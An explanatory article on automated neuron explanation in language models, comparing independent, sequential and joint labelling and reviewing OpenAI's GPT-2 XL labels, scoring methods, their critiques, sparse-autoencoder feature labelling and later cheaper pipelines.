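# Automated neuron explanation: labelling neurons independently, in sequence or jointly

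## Labelling neurons independently, in sequence or jointly

Automated neuron explanation uses a language model to write short, plain-language descriptions of the units inside a neural network. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers use a model for this because large networks have far too many units for people to inspect one by one. The usual procedure describes each unit independently. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied it to every neuron of the language model GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. This approach allows thousands of descriptions to be written in parallel, but it is open to doubt because the units of a network work together. Other methods label units in sequence, so that later labels build on earlier ones, or label whole groups of units jointly.

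### Neurons, features and their effects

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Every token has a long list of numbers attached to it, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to that list. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, often called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. The neurons sit in the feedforward part. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one of its intermediate dimensions. Neuron j multiplies the incoming list x by its own input weights wⱼ and applies a nonlinear function, which gives a single number, its activation:

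aⱼ = act(x · wⱼ)

The neuron fires when aⱼ is positive. It then adds aⱼ times a fixed list of output weights to the residual stream, which later layers can use. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. Adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by e², about 7.4.

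Labelling would be fairly easy if each neuron responded to one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. This works because only a few concepts are active on any one token. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) treats polysemanticity as a property of one neuron and superposition as a property of a whole layer. A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the layer had enough neurons for everything it represented.

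A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in an attempt to get cleaner units. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early application to language models, in which the features were labelled and scored with the same kind of procedure that OpenAI had used on neurons. A transcoder also has a large dictionary of sparse features, but it uses a feedforward layer's input to approximate that layer's output. This makes influence between features easy to calculate. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Insights* that the direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation on the current token multiplied by a fixed number from the weights. That number measures how far the earlier feature's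 output direction lines up with the later one's input direction. If the activation is 3 and the fixed number is 0.5, the earlier feature contributes 1.5, and the 0.5 can be calculated without running any text through the model.

Neurons are still useful units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce its behaviour almost perfectly on a test of subject-verb agreement, which makes neurons comparable to sparse autoencoder features. Many researchers had assumed that circuits, the sets of units and connections that together produce some behaviour, would be impractically large if made of neurons. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error of a learned dictionary. Both neurons and features can be labelled independently, in sequence or jointly.

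Ablation and attribution measure what a neuron does rather than when it fires. Ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and records what changes. Zero is simpler, but later layers may rarely receive that value in normal use. Attribution estimates the effect without intervening. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the target changes with the activation. A single backward pass gives an estimate for every neuron, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each. The estimate is exact only where the path from the neuron to the target is linear.

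### The three arrangements

Let Dᵢ be the data about neuron i, Lᵢ its label, and E the explainer, the language model that writes the label. Independent labelling is then

Lᵢ = E(Dᵢ)

No other label appears on the right-hand side, so order is irrelevant and all the calls can run in parallel.

In sequential labelling the explainer also receives labels that already exist:

Lᵢ = E(Dᵢ, L₁, …, Lᵢ₋₁)

The natural order for labelling neurons in sequence is by layer. Each neuron's label can then draw on the labels of neurons in the layers below, and neurons within the same layer can still be labelled in parallel.

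Joint labelling chooses the whole set together:

(L₁, …, Lₙ) = the set of labels with the highest S(L₁, …, Lₙ; D₁, …, Dₙ)

Here S is a score for the set of labels. If S is only a sum of separate scores, one per neuron, the best set consists of the best label for each neuron, which is the same result as labelling them independently. A joint method needs at least one term that involves two or more neurons, such as a penalty when neurons with opposite effects receive the same label. In practice, researchers seldom search over sets of labels. Instead, they group the neurons first and write one label per group, so each neuron's label depends on which others are in its group.

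The most common score for labels is of the separate kind. A second language model, the simulator, predicts a neuron's activations from the label alone, and the simulation score is the correlation between its predictions and the true activations. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, use the same measure for neurons in image models, with the presence of the labelled concept in each image in place of a simulated activation:

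ρ = average over inputs of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (σₐ σ_c)

In this formula, a is the neuron's activation, c is the predicted value or the presence of the concept, and σ is a standard deviation. The formula uses only one neuron's activations, so choosing the label with the highest ρ for every neuron in a network is still independent labelling.

From here on, "sequential" refers to an order across neurons, although people also use the word for several rounds of work on one neuron. For example, OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 propose counterexamples to a label and then revise the label in light of the neuron's activations on them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a related loop, which builds new inputs from a hypothesised concept and checks whether the neuron's activation changes as predicted. Each step in these loops depends on the one before, but all the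 steps concern the same neuron, so the loop for neuron 12 can run without any information about neuron 13. In the notation above, such a loop only makes E more elaborate.

### What the evidence contains, and what the label depends on

Golimblevskaia and colleagues write that automated interpretability methods analyse isolated features and so often miss the interactions between them. The complaint is fair, but "isolated" can mean two things, and a method can be isolated in either sense without the other. The evidence Dᵢ may leave out the unit's interactions (what makes it fire and what it changes downstream), or the label Lᵢ may be assigned independently of other labels.

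CircuitLens best demonstrates that a method can use evidence about interactions between features and still label each feature independently. It uses attribution to find which earlier tokens made a feature fire, which attention heads carried their influence, and which output tokens the feature then affected. It removes the rest of the text and gives the explainer the pattern that remains. Because it doesn't use the labels of other features, it could label every feature in parallel. WeightLens, introduced alongside it, is sequential because it goes through the layers in order and carries token descriptions forward from earlier features to later ones.

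Perhaps the two questions get confused because interactions are hard to describe without labels. "Receives strong input from neuron 4,113 of layer 5" doesn't help a reader or an explainer until neuron 4,113 has a label. A method can avoid this problem by tracing influence back to the input tokens and forward to the output logits, both of which are already readable. CircuitLens does roughly this, as does *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline for describing circuits. ADAG summarises each neuron by its attributions from input tokens and to output logits, then groups neurons with similar summaries and labels the groups, which makes it a joint method as well.

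A method can also be joint while using very little evidence about interactions between features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) first label each feature separately, using five texts that activate it and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. A language model then sorts those labels into named groups, seeing up to 50 at a time. They list as a limitation that the grouping step does not use the attributions between features.

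| Method | Evidence for the label | Dependence on other units' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | The neuron's own activations | None (independent) |
| CircuitLens | Activations, plus attributions into and out of the feature | None (independent) |
| WeightLens | Weights linking the feature to tokens and to earlier features | Uses descriptions from earlier layers (sequential) |
| Patel and colleagues | Activating texts and promoted tokens | None for features; groups come from many labels together (joint) |
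| ADAG | Attributions from input tokens and to output logits | One label per group of neurons (joint) |

Whether a single label is right probably depends more on the evidence used than on whether neurons are labelled independently, in sequence or jointly. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might be signalling that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might be advancing a count of sentences, and a label based on activations cannot distinguish the two. The labels of neighbouring neurons would not settle the question if they were also based on activations alone. Measuring the neuron's effect on the output might settle it, and this does not require labels for other neurons.

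One neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct influences the model's answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Its label, made from its activations, is about the word "is" in references to state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled this neuron's activation up and down on 50 such questions and could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. The label correctly describes when the neuron fires but gives little hint that the neuron pushes the model towards naming a capital.

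### Costs on GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, 307,200 in all. If labelling a neuron once takes one call to the explainer, independent labelling needs 307,200 calls in a single round. Labelling layer by layer needs the same number of calls but 48 rounds, because each layer has to wait for the one below. Revising each neuron's label independently for five rounds takes more calls, about 1.5 million, but far fewer rounds than labelling layer by layer.

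The delay from labelling neurons in sequence depends on how many calls can run at once. If each call took ten seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, and there were no limit on parallel calls, independent labelling would finish in ten seconds and layer-by-layer labelling in eight minutes. A strict order in which each neuron waited for the one before it would take 36 days. With a limit of 1,000 calls at once, independent labelling would take 308 batches, or 51 minutes. Layer-by-layer labelling would need seven batches per layer, or 336 in total, and would take 56 minutes, only five minutes longer. Lost time is therefore a weak argument against labelling by layer. A better objection is that a wrong label in a low layer can cause errors in the labels above it.

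Comparing neurons with one another is another matter. The number of pairs is

307,200 × 307,199 / 2 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁰

A language model running 1,000 comparisons at a time, at ten seconds each, would need about 15 years to finish them. Choosing the labels jointly by brute force is even less practical, because just ten neurons with 20 candidate labels each allow about 10¹³ combinations.

Neurons can also be compared without a language model. OpenAI's released code for GPT-2 defines the connection strength between two neurons in different layers as a product of weights: the output weights of the earlier neuron, a scaling factor, and the input weights of the later one. Each of those lists has 1,600 entries in GPT-2 XL, so computing every pair takes about 7.5 × 10¹³ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in under a minute. The result is a rough guide at best, since Golimblevskaia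 and colleagues, working with transcoder features, found that strong connections in the weights do not always hold in real contexts. Still, it could narrow billions of pairs down to a list that a language model can handle.

The other way to reduce the work is to label only part of the network. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues traced a circuit of 257 neurons. That leaves 32,896 pairs, which would take between five and six minutes on the assumptions above. Patel and colleagues avoid pairs altogether by working through their labels in batches, and report a cost of around $0.60 for a graph of about 585 features. The smaller workload helps explain why joint methods mostly start from one prompt or one task.

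### Two neurons that cancel

A toy example shows what can go wrong even when each label is perfect on its own. Neurons A and B both have activation 1 on the token "Dallas" and 0 on every other token. When they fire, A adds 2 to the logit of "Austin" and B subtracts 2 from it. Suppose the logit of "Austin" is 5 with both neurons in place.

| Neurons removed | Logit of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
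| A | 3 |
| B | 7 |
| A and B | 5 |

An explainer that works from activations gets identical data for A and B, so it labels both "the word Dallas". The simulator then predicts 1 on "Dallas" and 0 elsewhere, and both labels get a perfect score, a correlation of 1. But the labels can't be used to predict what happens when the neurons are removed. Removing A alone divides the odds of "Austin" by 7.4, removing B alone multiplies them by 7.4, and removing both changes nothing.

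Better evidence solves part of the problem without joint labelling. The attribution of A to "Austin" is 1 × 2 = 2 and that of B is 1 × (−2) = −2, so an independent method with access to these numbers could write "fires on Dallas, raises Austin" for A and "fires on Dallas, lowers Austin" for B. Both labels describe cause and effect correctly, but they omit the size of each effect, so a reader can't tell from them whether A and B cancel or one outweighs the other. To find out, somebody has to add up the effects or ablate A and B together.

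Labelling in layer order may not help at all. If A and B sit in the same layer, neither label is ready when the explainer writes the other. If B sits higher, its label can mention A, but the label of A is already fixed. A joint method could get the pair right, provided that its score includes the effect of removing both. (A redundant pair, where either neuron can do the job alone, misleads in a different way, since removing one at a time shows no effect.)

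The example is artificial because both neurons act directly on the logit, with no later layers to react to the change, and because two neurons that cancelled on every input would be of little use in a trained network. But what a neuron fires on and what it causes can also differ in real models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL in two ways. The first test checks whether a neuron fires on all and only the inputs its label picks out, and the second checks whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles the concept. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates on the first test, and their neurons showed little or no causal effect on the second.

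Opposed neurons also occur in real models. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues report that neurons with similar input attributions often push the output in opposite directions. On the Dallas question, the probability of "Austin" was 96.5%. It rose to 98.4% when they removed a group that suppresses the names of southern capitals, and fell to 52.7% when they removed a group tied to Dallas and Texas. They designed their grouping to separate neurons with opposing effects because ADAG describes a group by the average contribution of its members, which would be zero for the toy pair's 2 and −2.

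## Labelling every neuron of GPT-2 XL: OpenAI, 2023

Researchers labelled the units of image models one at a time for several years before anyone used GPT-4 to label neurons. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used images with pixels labelled for more than a thousand concepts, such as lamps, legs and the colour red. They marked the regions where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with each concept's pixels using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. They labelled each unit with the concept that had the highest IoU, provided it was above 0.04, a lenient threshold. To test whether labelling single units makes sense, they randomly rotated the 256 units in one layer of the image classifier AlexNet, which keeps all the layer's information but mixes it across units. After the rotation,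 80% fewer concepts had a matching unit, so the original units matched concepts better than arbitrary directions did.

A single concept was often a poor fit, however. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, joined concepts into formulas with AND, OR and NOT. One unit that *Network Dissection* labels "bullring" turned out to respond to sports fields in general, apart from football fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17 with a formula of ten concepts. They judged 31% of a sample of 128 neurons to be polysemantic. Their search kept only the ten best formulas at each step and could miss better ones, a gap that *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) closes with an exact search. Both early methods could only use concepts that somebody had already marked in the images. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced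 MILAN, which writes free text instead. People described what the 15 most activating images had in common for each of 20,000 units, and a captioning model learned from their descriptions. For a new unit with images E, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any unit. All of these methods label each unit without reference to the others.

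### From text excerpts to a label

Bills and colleagues brought free-text labelling to language models, using GPT-4 instead of a specially trained captioner. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the OpenAI team first ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they then took the five excerpts with the highest activation on any one token. (Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give 50,000 texts and the top 20.) The team had found that GPT-4 wrote better labels from highly activating excerpts than from random ones. But the top five excerpts show only a neuron's strongest responses, so if a polysemantic neuron responds most strongly to one of its concepts, all five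 may be about that concept.

The explainer, GPT-4, receives these excerpts with one token per line and the neuron's activation beside it, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt also contains a few worked examples. GPT-4 then writes a short phrase, such as "days of the week". It has no information about the neuron's weights, other neurons, or what GPT-2 XL predicts next.

The layout of the list seems to have only a modest effect on scores. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler layouts, including plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, which cut the length of the prompt by more than half. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, that layout raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the differences between layouts were not statistically significant overall. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* still uses the original layout, with newer explainers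 such as GPT-4o.

OpenAI had evidence about interactions between neurons but did not use it in the main labelling procedure. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, describes files that list, for each neuron, the earlier and later neurons with the strongest positive and negative connections to it. The team released these weight-based lists separately from the labels. They also grouped neurons only after labelling them. In a passage that the blogger Willison (2023) quotes, the team describe converting the finished labels into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), clustering those, and asking GPT-4 to name each cluster. Two neurons could therefore share a cluster because their labels had similar wording, whether or not they worked together in GPT-2 XL, and clustering did not change the labels.

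### Simulation and scoring

For the simulation score, GPT-4 is also the simulator and predicts activations on text that the explainer did not see. Most neurons fire so rarely that a random sample of text may contain hardly any activations to predict, so the main score combines excerpts with top activations and random excerpts. Jing Huang and colleagues, who tested the labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, report that it uses five of each.

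In a small example with invented activations, the label is "days of the week" and the text is "They met on Monday at noon".

| Token | True activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| They | 0 | 0 |
| met | 0 | 0 |
| on | 2 | 0 |
| Monday | 10 | 9 |
| at | 0 | 0 |
| noon | 0 | 3 |

Both columns have a mean of 2. After subtracting it, multiply the two columns together token by token and add up the products, which gives 66. The squared differences from the mean add up to 80 for the true activations and 66 for the simulated ones. The score is

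ρ = 66 / √(80 × 66) ≈ 0.91

Now suppose that the neuron fires on a day only when "on" comes before it. Add a second sentence, "Thursday is usually a quiet day", on which the neuron stays at 0 throughout. The simulator knows only the label, so it predicts 9 for "Thursday" and 3 for "day". Over all twelve tokens the score becomes

ρ = 66 / √(92 × 132) ≈ 0.60

The label and the neuron are the same in both calculations. Whether this label scores 0.91 or 0.60 depends on whether a sentence like the second one is in the sample, and it often won't be. Huang and colleagues make the point with a neuron that fires on "2000" but carries the label "year 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", so only the five random ones can expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

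1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The label will nearly always get a perfect score although half of it is wrong.

Feldhus and Kopf point out that the simulator is another opaque language model, so a high score may partly reflect its skill at guessing patterns as well as the quality of the label. A label could also, in principle, help the simulator in a way that people cannot understand. OpenAI checked for this and found that people also preferred the higher-scoring labels.

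A more demanding measure, ablation scoring, puts the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones and records how far the model's predictions for the next token move. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in words is

score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron fixed at its mean)

The ablation score is 1 if the simulated values leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. OpenAI considered this the better standard but mostly used correlation, which takes much less compute and which it found to be a reasonable substitute. A label can get a high ablation score without describing the neuron's effect. The two cancelling neurons from the toy example, one raising "Austin" and the other lowering it, would both get a perfect score with the label "the word Dallas", because the simulator could use that label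 to reproduce their activations exactly.

Revising a label against counterexamples can fill some of the gaps in the sample. For the invented neuron above, GPT-4 might write sentences that begin with a day. The activations would be 0, and GPT-4 could narrow the label to "days of the week after 'on'". Later systems extended revision into longer series of experiments, but revision can only correct mistakes that GPT-4 tests for.

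### Results and stated limits

OpenAI published its labels and scores in May 2023 and reported that just over 1,000 labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700, or 0.6%. OpenAI wrote that the vast majority scored poorly, and the average score in layer 10 was 0.147. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variation in a neuron's activation, and one of 0.147 to about 2%. OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting, and said that GPT-4 had failed to explain many of the interesting ones. Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were in early layers.

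Scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable, though even GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. They fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger subject models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. This was a problem because OpenAI hoped eventually to interpret its largest models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original. The median error in GPT-2 Small's activations was 0.009, and OpenAI described the model's behaviour as very similar with both functions.

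Low scores could mean that GPT-4 explains neurons badly or that many neurons have no short explanation. One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that the second is a large part of the problem. The team started with a random direction, meaning a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. GPT-4 labelled it, the team adjusted the weights so that the direction's activations fitted the simulator's predictions better, and they then repeated both steps. In layer 10 the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the neurons. The comparison favours the directions, because the team optimised only them for the score. Still, the same explainer could evidently do much better with different units. This is consistent with the rotation test on AlexNet, since neurons can be easier to label than random directions but harder than well-chosen ones. Sparse autoencoders produce many such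 well-chosen directions, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that their features are much more interpretable than neurons.

OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons may be too complicated for a short phrase, or may represent concepts for which people have no words. The labels also omit a neuron's downstream effects, as in the full-stop example, and don't explain how earlier layers produce its activation. A label therefore describes a correlation found in one collection of text, and OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label could fail badly on unfamiliar text. For example, if a neuron fires on "Monday" because of the "on" before it, a label that mentions only days will be right only when the two words appear together.

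Labelling individual neurons was a simple but expensive first step towards the team's goal of automatically finding and explaining whole circuits of neurons and attention heads. EleutherAI, a research group that later built a cheaper pipeline, estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 to explain 1.5 million features.

### Testing the best labels

In their first test, the observational mode, Huang and colleagues gave the labels a fair chance by sampling 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored highest (at least 0.8).

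A label should fit all the inputs that activate its neuron and no others, so they built two sets of sentences for every neuron. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and wrote a sentence around each. The neuron should activate on all of them. For the second set, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those strings fitted the label. A manual check found that over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

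The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that their labels picked out (the precision). Of the strings on which they fired, only 50% fitted the label (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when labels and neurons were paired at random. So the labels contained real information, but they were wrong often enough that Huang and colleagues thought it risky to rely on them. Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score, but all 300 had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, and one would expect a weak correlation over so narrow a range.

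The test is also harsher than the one for which GPT-4 wrote the labels. It counts any positive activation as firing, whereas GPT-4 was shown only the strongest activations. Some of the missing recall may come from weak activations that the labels weren't meant to cover, but this can't explain all the errors. One neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When Huang and colleagues replaced each word for "minor" with its opposite, such as "major" or "drastic", the neuron's activations were about as high as before. It seems to respond to the size of a change, large or small. Of the 100 labels they inspected by hand, at least six had this problem with antonyms. The "days of the week" neuron in the scoring example also has a real counterpart, which fires on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on" and doesn't fire on days without "on" before them. In most of the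 errors, though, the neuron fired on something coherent but unrelated to its label, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

Part of the problem is that the labels are often ambiguous, so the simulator and anyone else who uses them have to guess when a neuron should fire. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta or only things that go on a pizza. Other labels name a general category and then add "specifically" and a narrower one, which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on the rest of the general category.

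### Swapping activations

A neuron can carry information that the model never uses, so the second test, the intervention mode, measures causal effects. The researchers need tasks that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They run the model on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023 and record the neuron's activation. Then they run the original sentence with that recorded value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron doesn't control it, at least in this task.

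They did this for groups of neurons as well as single ones. The concepts included numbers, verbs and locations, and the labels that mention them make up about 27% of the total. The tasks included unit conversion, verb tense and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they used OpenAI's labels and scores to choose a percentage of neurons, swapped all their activations, and counted how often the output changed as predicted. They compared this with choosing the same number of neurons at random, and with ignoring the labels and choosing the same number whose activations were high on words for the concept and low on other words.

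On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. The exception was numbers, where neurons chosen by label had more effect than random ones but far less than neurons chosen directly by activation. The activation method had an advantage because it selected neurons using the test sentences themselves. Still, activations alone were enough to find neurons that mattered, so turning them into labels had lost useful information. Looking up the neurons that GPT-4 had associated with locations, for example, would have been little help in editing the model's knowledge of locations.

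No single neuron that the researchers tried changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best matched a concept accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons. In the middle and later layers, they had to swap neurons across several consecutive layers before they saw any effect. They concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causal effects, and that explanations should cover how groups of neurons act together.

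The evidence for that conclusion is good but incomplete. When many neurons carry the same information, swapping one of them may leave the answer unchanged even if that neuron contributes to it. A single neuron can also sometimes matter a great deal, like the one that Arora and colleagues scaled in Llama, although scaling, unlike swapping, can push an activation well outside its usual range.

Grouping neurons by their existing labels doesn't solve the problem either. In another observational test, Huang and colleagues took the neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to a given label and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of their activations) to detect the concept. They trained the same kind of probe on randomly chosen neurons.

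| Neurons in the probe | F1, chosen by label | F1, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Larger groups detected the concept better, but the advantage of choosing them by label shrank from 0.31 to 0.04. Huang and colleagues suggest that the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. Information about these concepts also seems to be spread so widely that almost any 16 neurons are enough, provided that something learns how to combine them. The labels do not contain the weights needed to combine the neurons, and an explainer that processes one neuron at a time cannot find those weights.

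## Independent labelling of millions of features

A sparse autoencoder can find useful weighted combinations of activations without any labels, and researchers can then label each combination independently. This two-step method has produced catalogues of millions of features. Independent labelling takes little compute and also works on ordinary neurons.

### One joint step, then many independent ones

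Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The first part of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns the layer's activations x into feature activations, nearly all of them zero:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and eᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the original activations from the features:

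x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, a fixed list of numbers that the feature adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, with λ setting how heavily, and so keeps most features at zero.

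This step is joint because the reconstruction is a sum over all the features. Suppose x extends 10 units in some direction and feature A already supplies 7 of them. Feature B only has to supply the other 3, and if A changed, the best value for B would change too. Once training ends, the directions are fixed and an explainer can label A without any information about B. But a new dictionary generally needs new labels. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features.

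The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features. About 65% of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million to label. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. No explainer can label what the reconstruction misses, because no feature represents it.

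Labelling features would be wasted effort if they merely copied neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of features from their one-million-feature dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so even the best-matching neuron accounted for at most 9% of the feature's variation. The test compares each feature with one neuron at a time, so it rules out one-to-one copies but not features that combine a handful of neurons. The researchers also had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict their activations from the labels. The predictions were significantly more accurate for features on average. When they inspected 50 features and 50 neurons themselves, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

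For some features, the label also predicted how activating the feature would change Claude's output. One feature fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another fires on bugs in code, and forcing it on while Claude processed correct code made Claude produce an error message. The researchers chose these features by hand, so they are evidence that labels can predict effects, but not that most do. The researchers also had trouble measuring whether a feature fires on all the text that fits its label.

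### Cheaper scoring at EleutherAI

In July 2024, EleutherAI released a pipeline that labels and scores features for much less money. The explainer receives ordinary text with the active tokens marked by double angle brackets, instead of a list with a number beside every token. But most of the saving comes from the scoring, because simulation requires a prediction for every token, whereas in detection a judge model reads the feature's label and only has to identify which whole texts activate the feature.

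For each feature, the pipeline selects 50 texts that activate it, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random texts that don't. The judge sees five texts at a time. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating texts it accepts and the share of non-activating texts it rejects. A judge that accepted all 70 texts would be right on 50 of them, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

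In fuzzing, a stricter test, the judge is given 70 activating texts, 50 with the correct tokens marked and 20 with random tokens marked, and has to pick out the correct markings. A label that captures only the general topic of a text should do worse on fuzzing than on detection.

EleutherAI gave these costs per million features, at prices from July 2024:

| Step | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
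|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | $4,700 | $96,000 |

For 1.5 million features of GPT-2, EleutherAI estimated a total cost of $1,300 (about 0.09 cents per feature) with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 (0.6 cents) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against about $200,000 (13 cents) for earlier methods. With either model in the table, simulating activations costs nearly 30 times as much as writing the labels, so most of the old method's cost came from checking them. The cheaper scores are only a rough substitute for simulation, since their average has a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, though EleutherAI doesn't regard simulation as the true measure either.

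The choice of texts also affected the labels. For GPT-2, labels scored higher when the explainer was given texts from the whole activation range rather than only the top-activating ones, which tend to produce labels that are too narrow. Some of that gain is expected, because the scoring texts also come from the whole range.

Surprisingly, giving the explainer extra information, such as the tokens that a feature promotes in the output, did not significantly raise the scores. EleutherAI attributed this to explainer models that focused on irrelevant details and produced vague labels, but the scoring method is also partly responsible. In a small Pythia model, one feature fires on an assortment of function words and punctuation marks that suggests no sensible label, but it promotes "she", "her" and similar words. When given those tokens, the explainer included female pronouns in its label. Detection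 scoring can't reward this, because the judge uses the label to predict which texts activate the feature, and the pronouns describe the feature's effect on the output. An independent method can therefore use evidence about a feature's effects without scoring higher, unless the scoring also tests those effects.

The non-activating texts are also often too easy because, like the random excerpts in OpenAI's score, they rarely contain the near misses that would show that a label is too broad. In fuzzing, the judge largely failed to notice wrongly marked tokens, even though the pipeline had chosen them at random.

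### Every neuron of Llama 3.1 8B

Transluce, a research lab, applied independent labelling to neurons again, partly to avoid the cost of training a dictionary. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons in the feedforward layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neurons in this model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, so they labelled the two signs separately. For example, one neuron has strongly negative activations on places in the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive ones on phrases such as "east coast".

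Their main technique was to write many labels for a neuron and keep the one with the best simulation score. For one neuron in the last layer, five labels scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The worst label described technical information and official documentation, while the best listed word fragments, including "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The neuron responds to the letters "ab" in several languages, which is easy to miss when reading the texts for their subject matter.

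Scoring so many attempts with a large general-purpose model would have been too expensive, so they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict all the activations in a text in a single pass. They then had GPT-4o mini write 50 labels for each sign of 2,000 neurons, fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones, and used the fine-tuned model to write 25 labels for each sign of every neuron, about 23 million in total. Writing these labels cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174, or 4.6 cents per neuron altogether. This is more than EleutherAI's figure per feature, but it covers 50 candidate labels instead of one.

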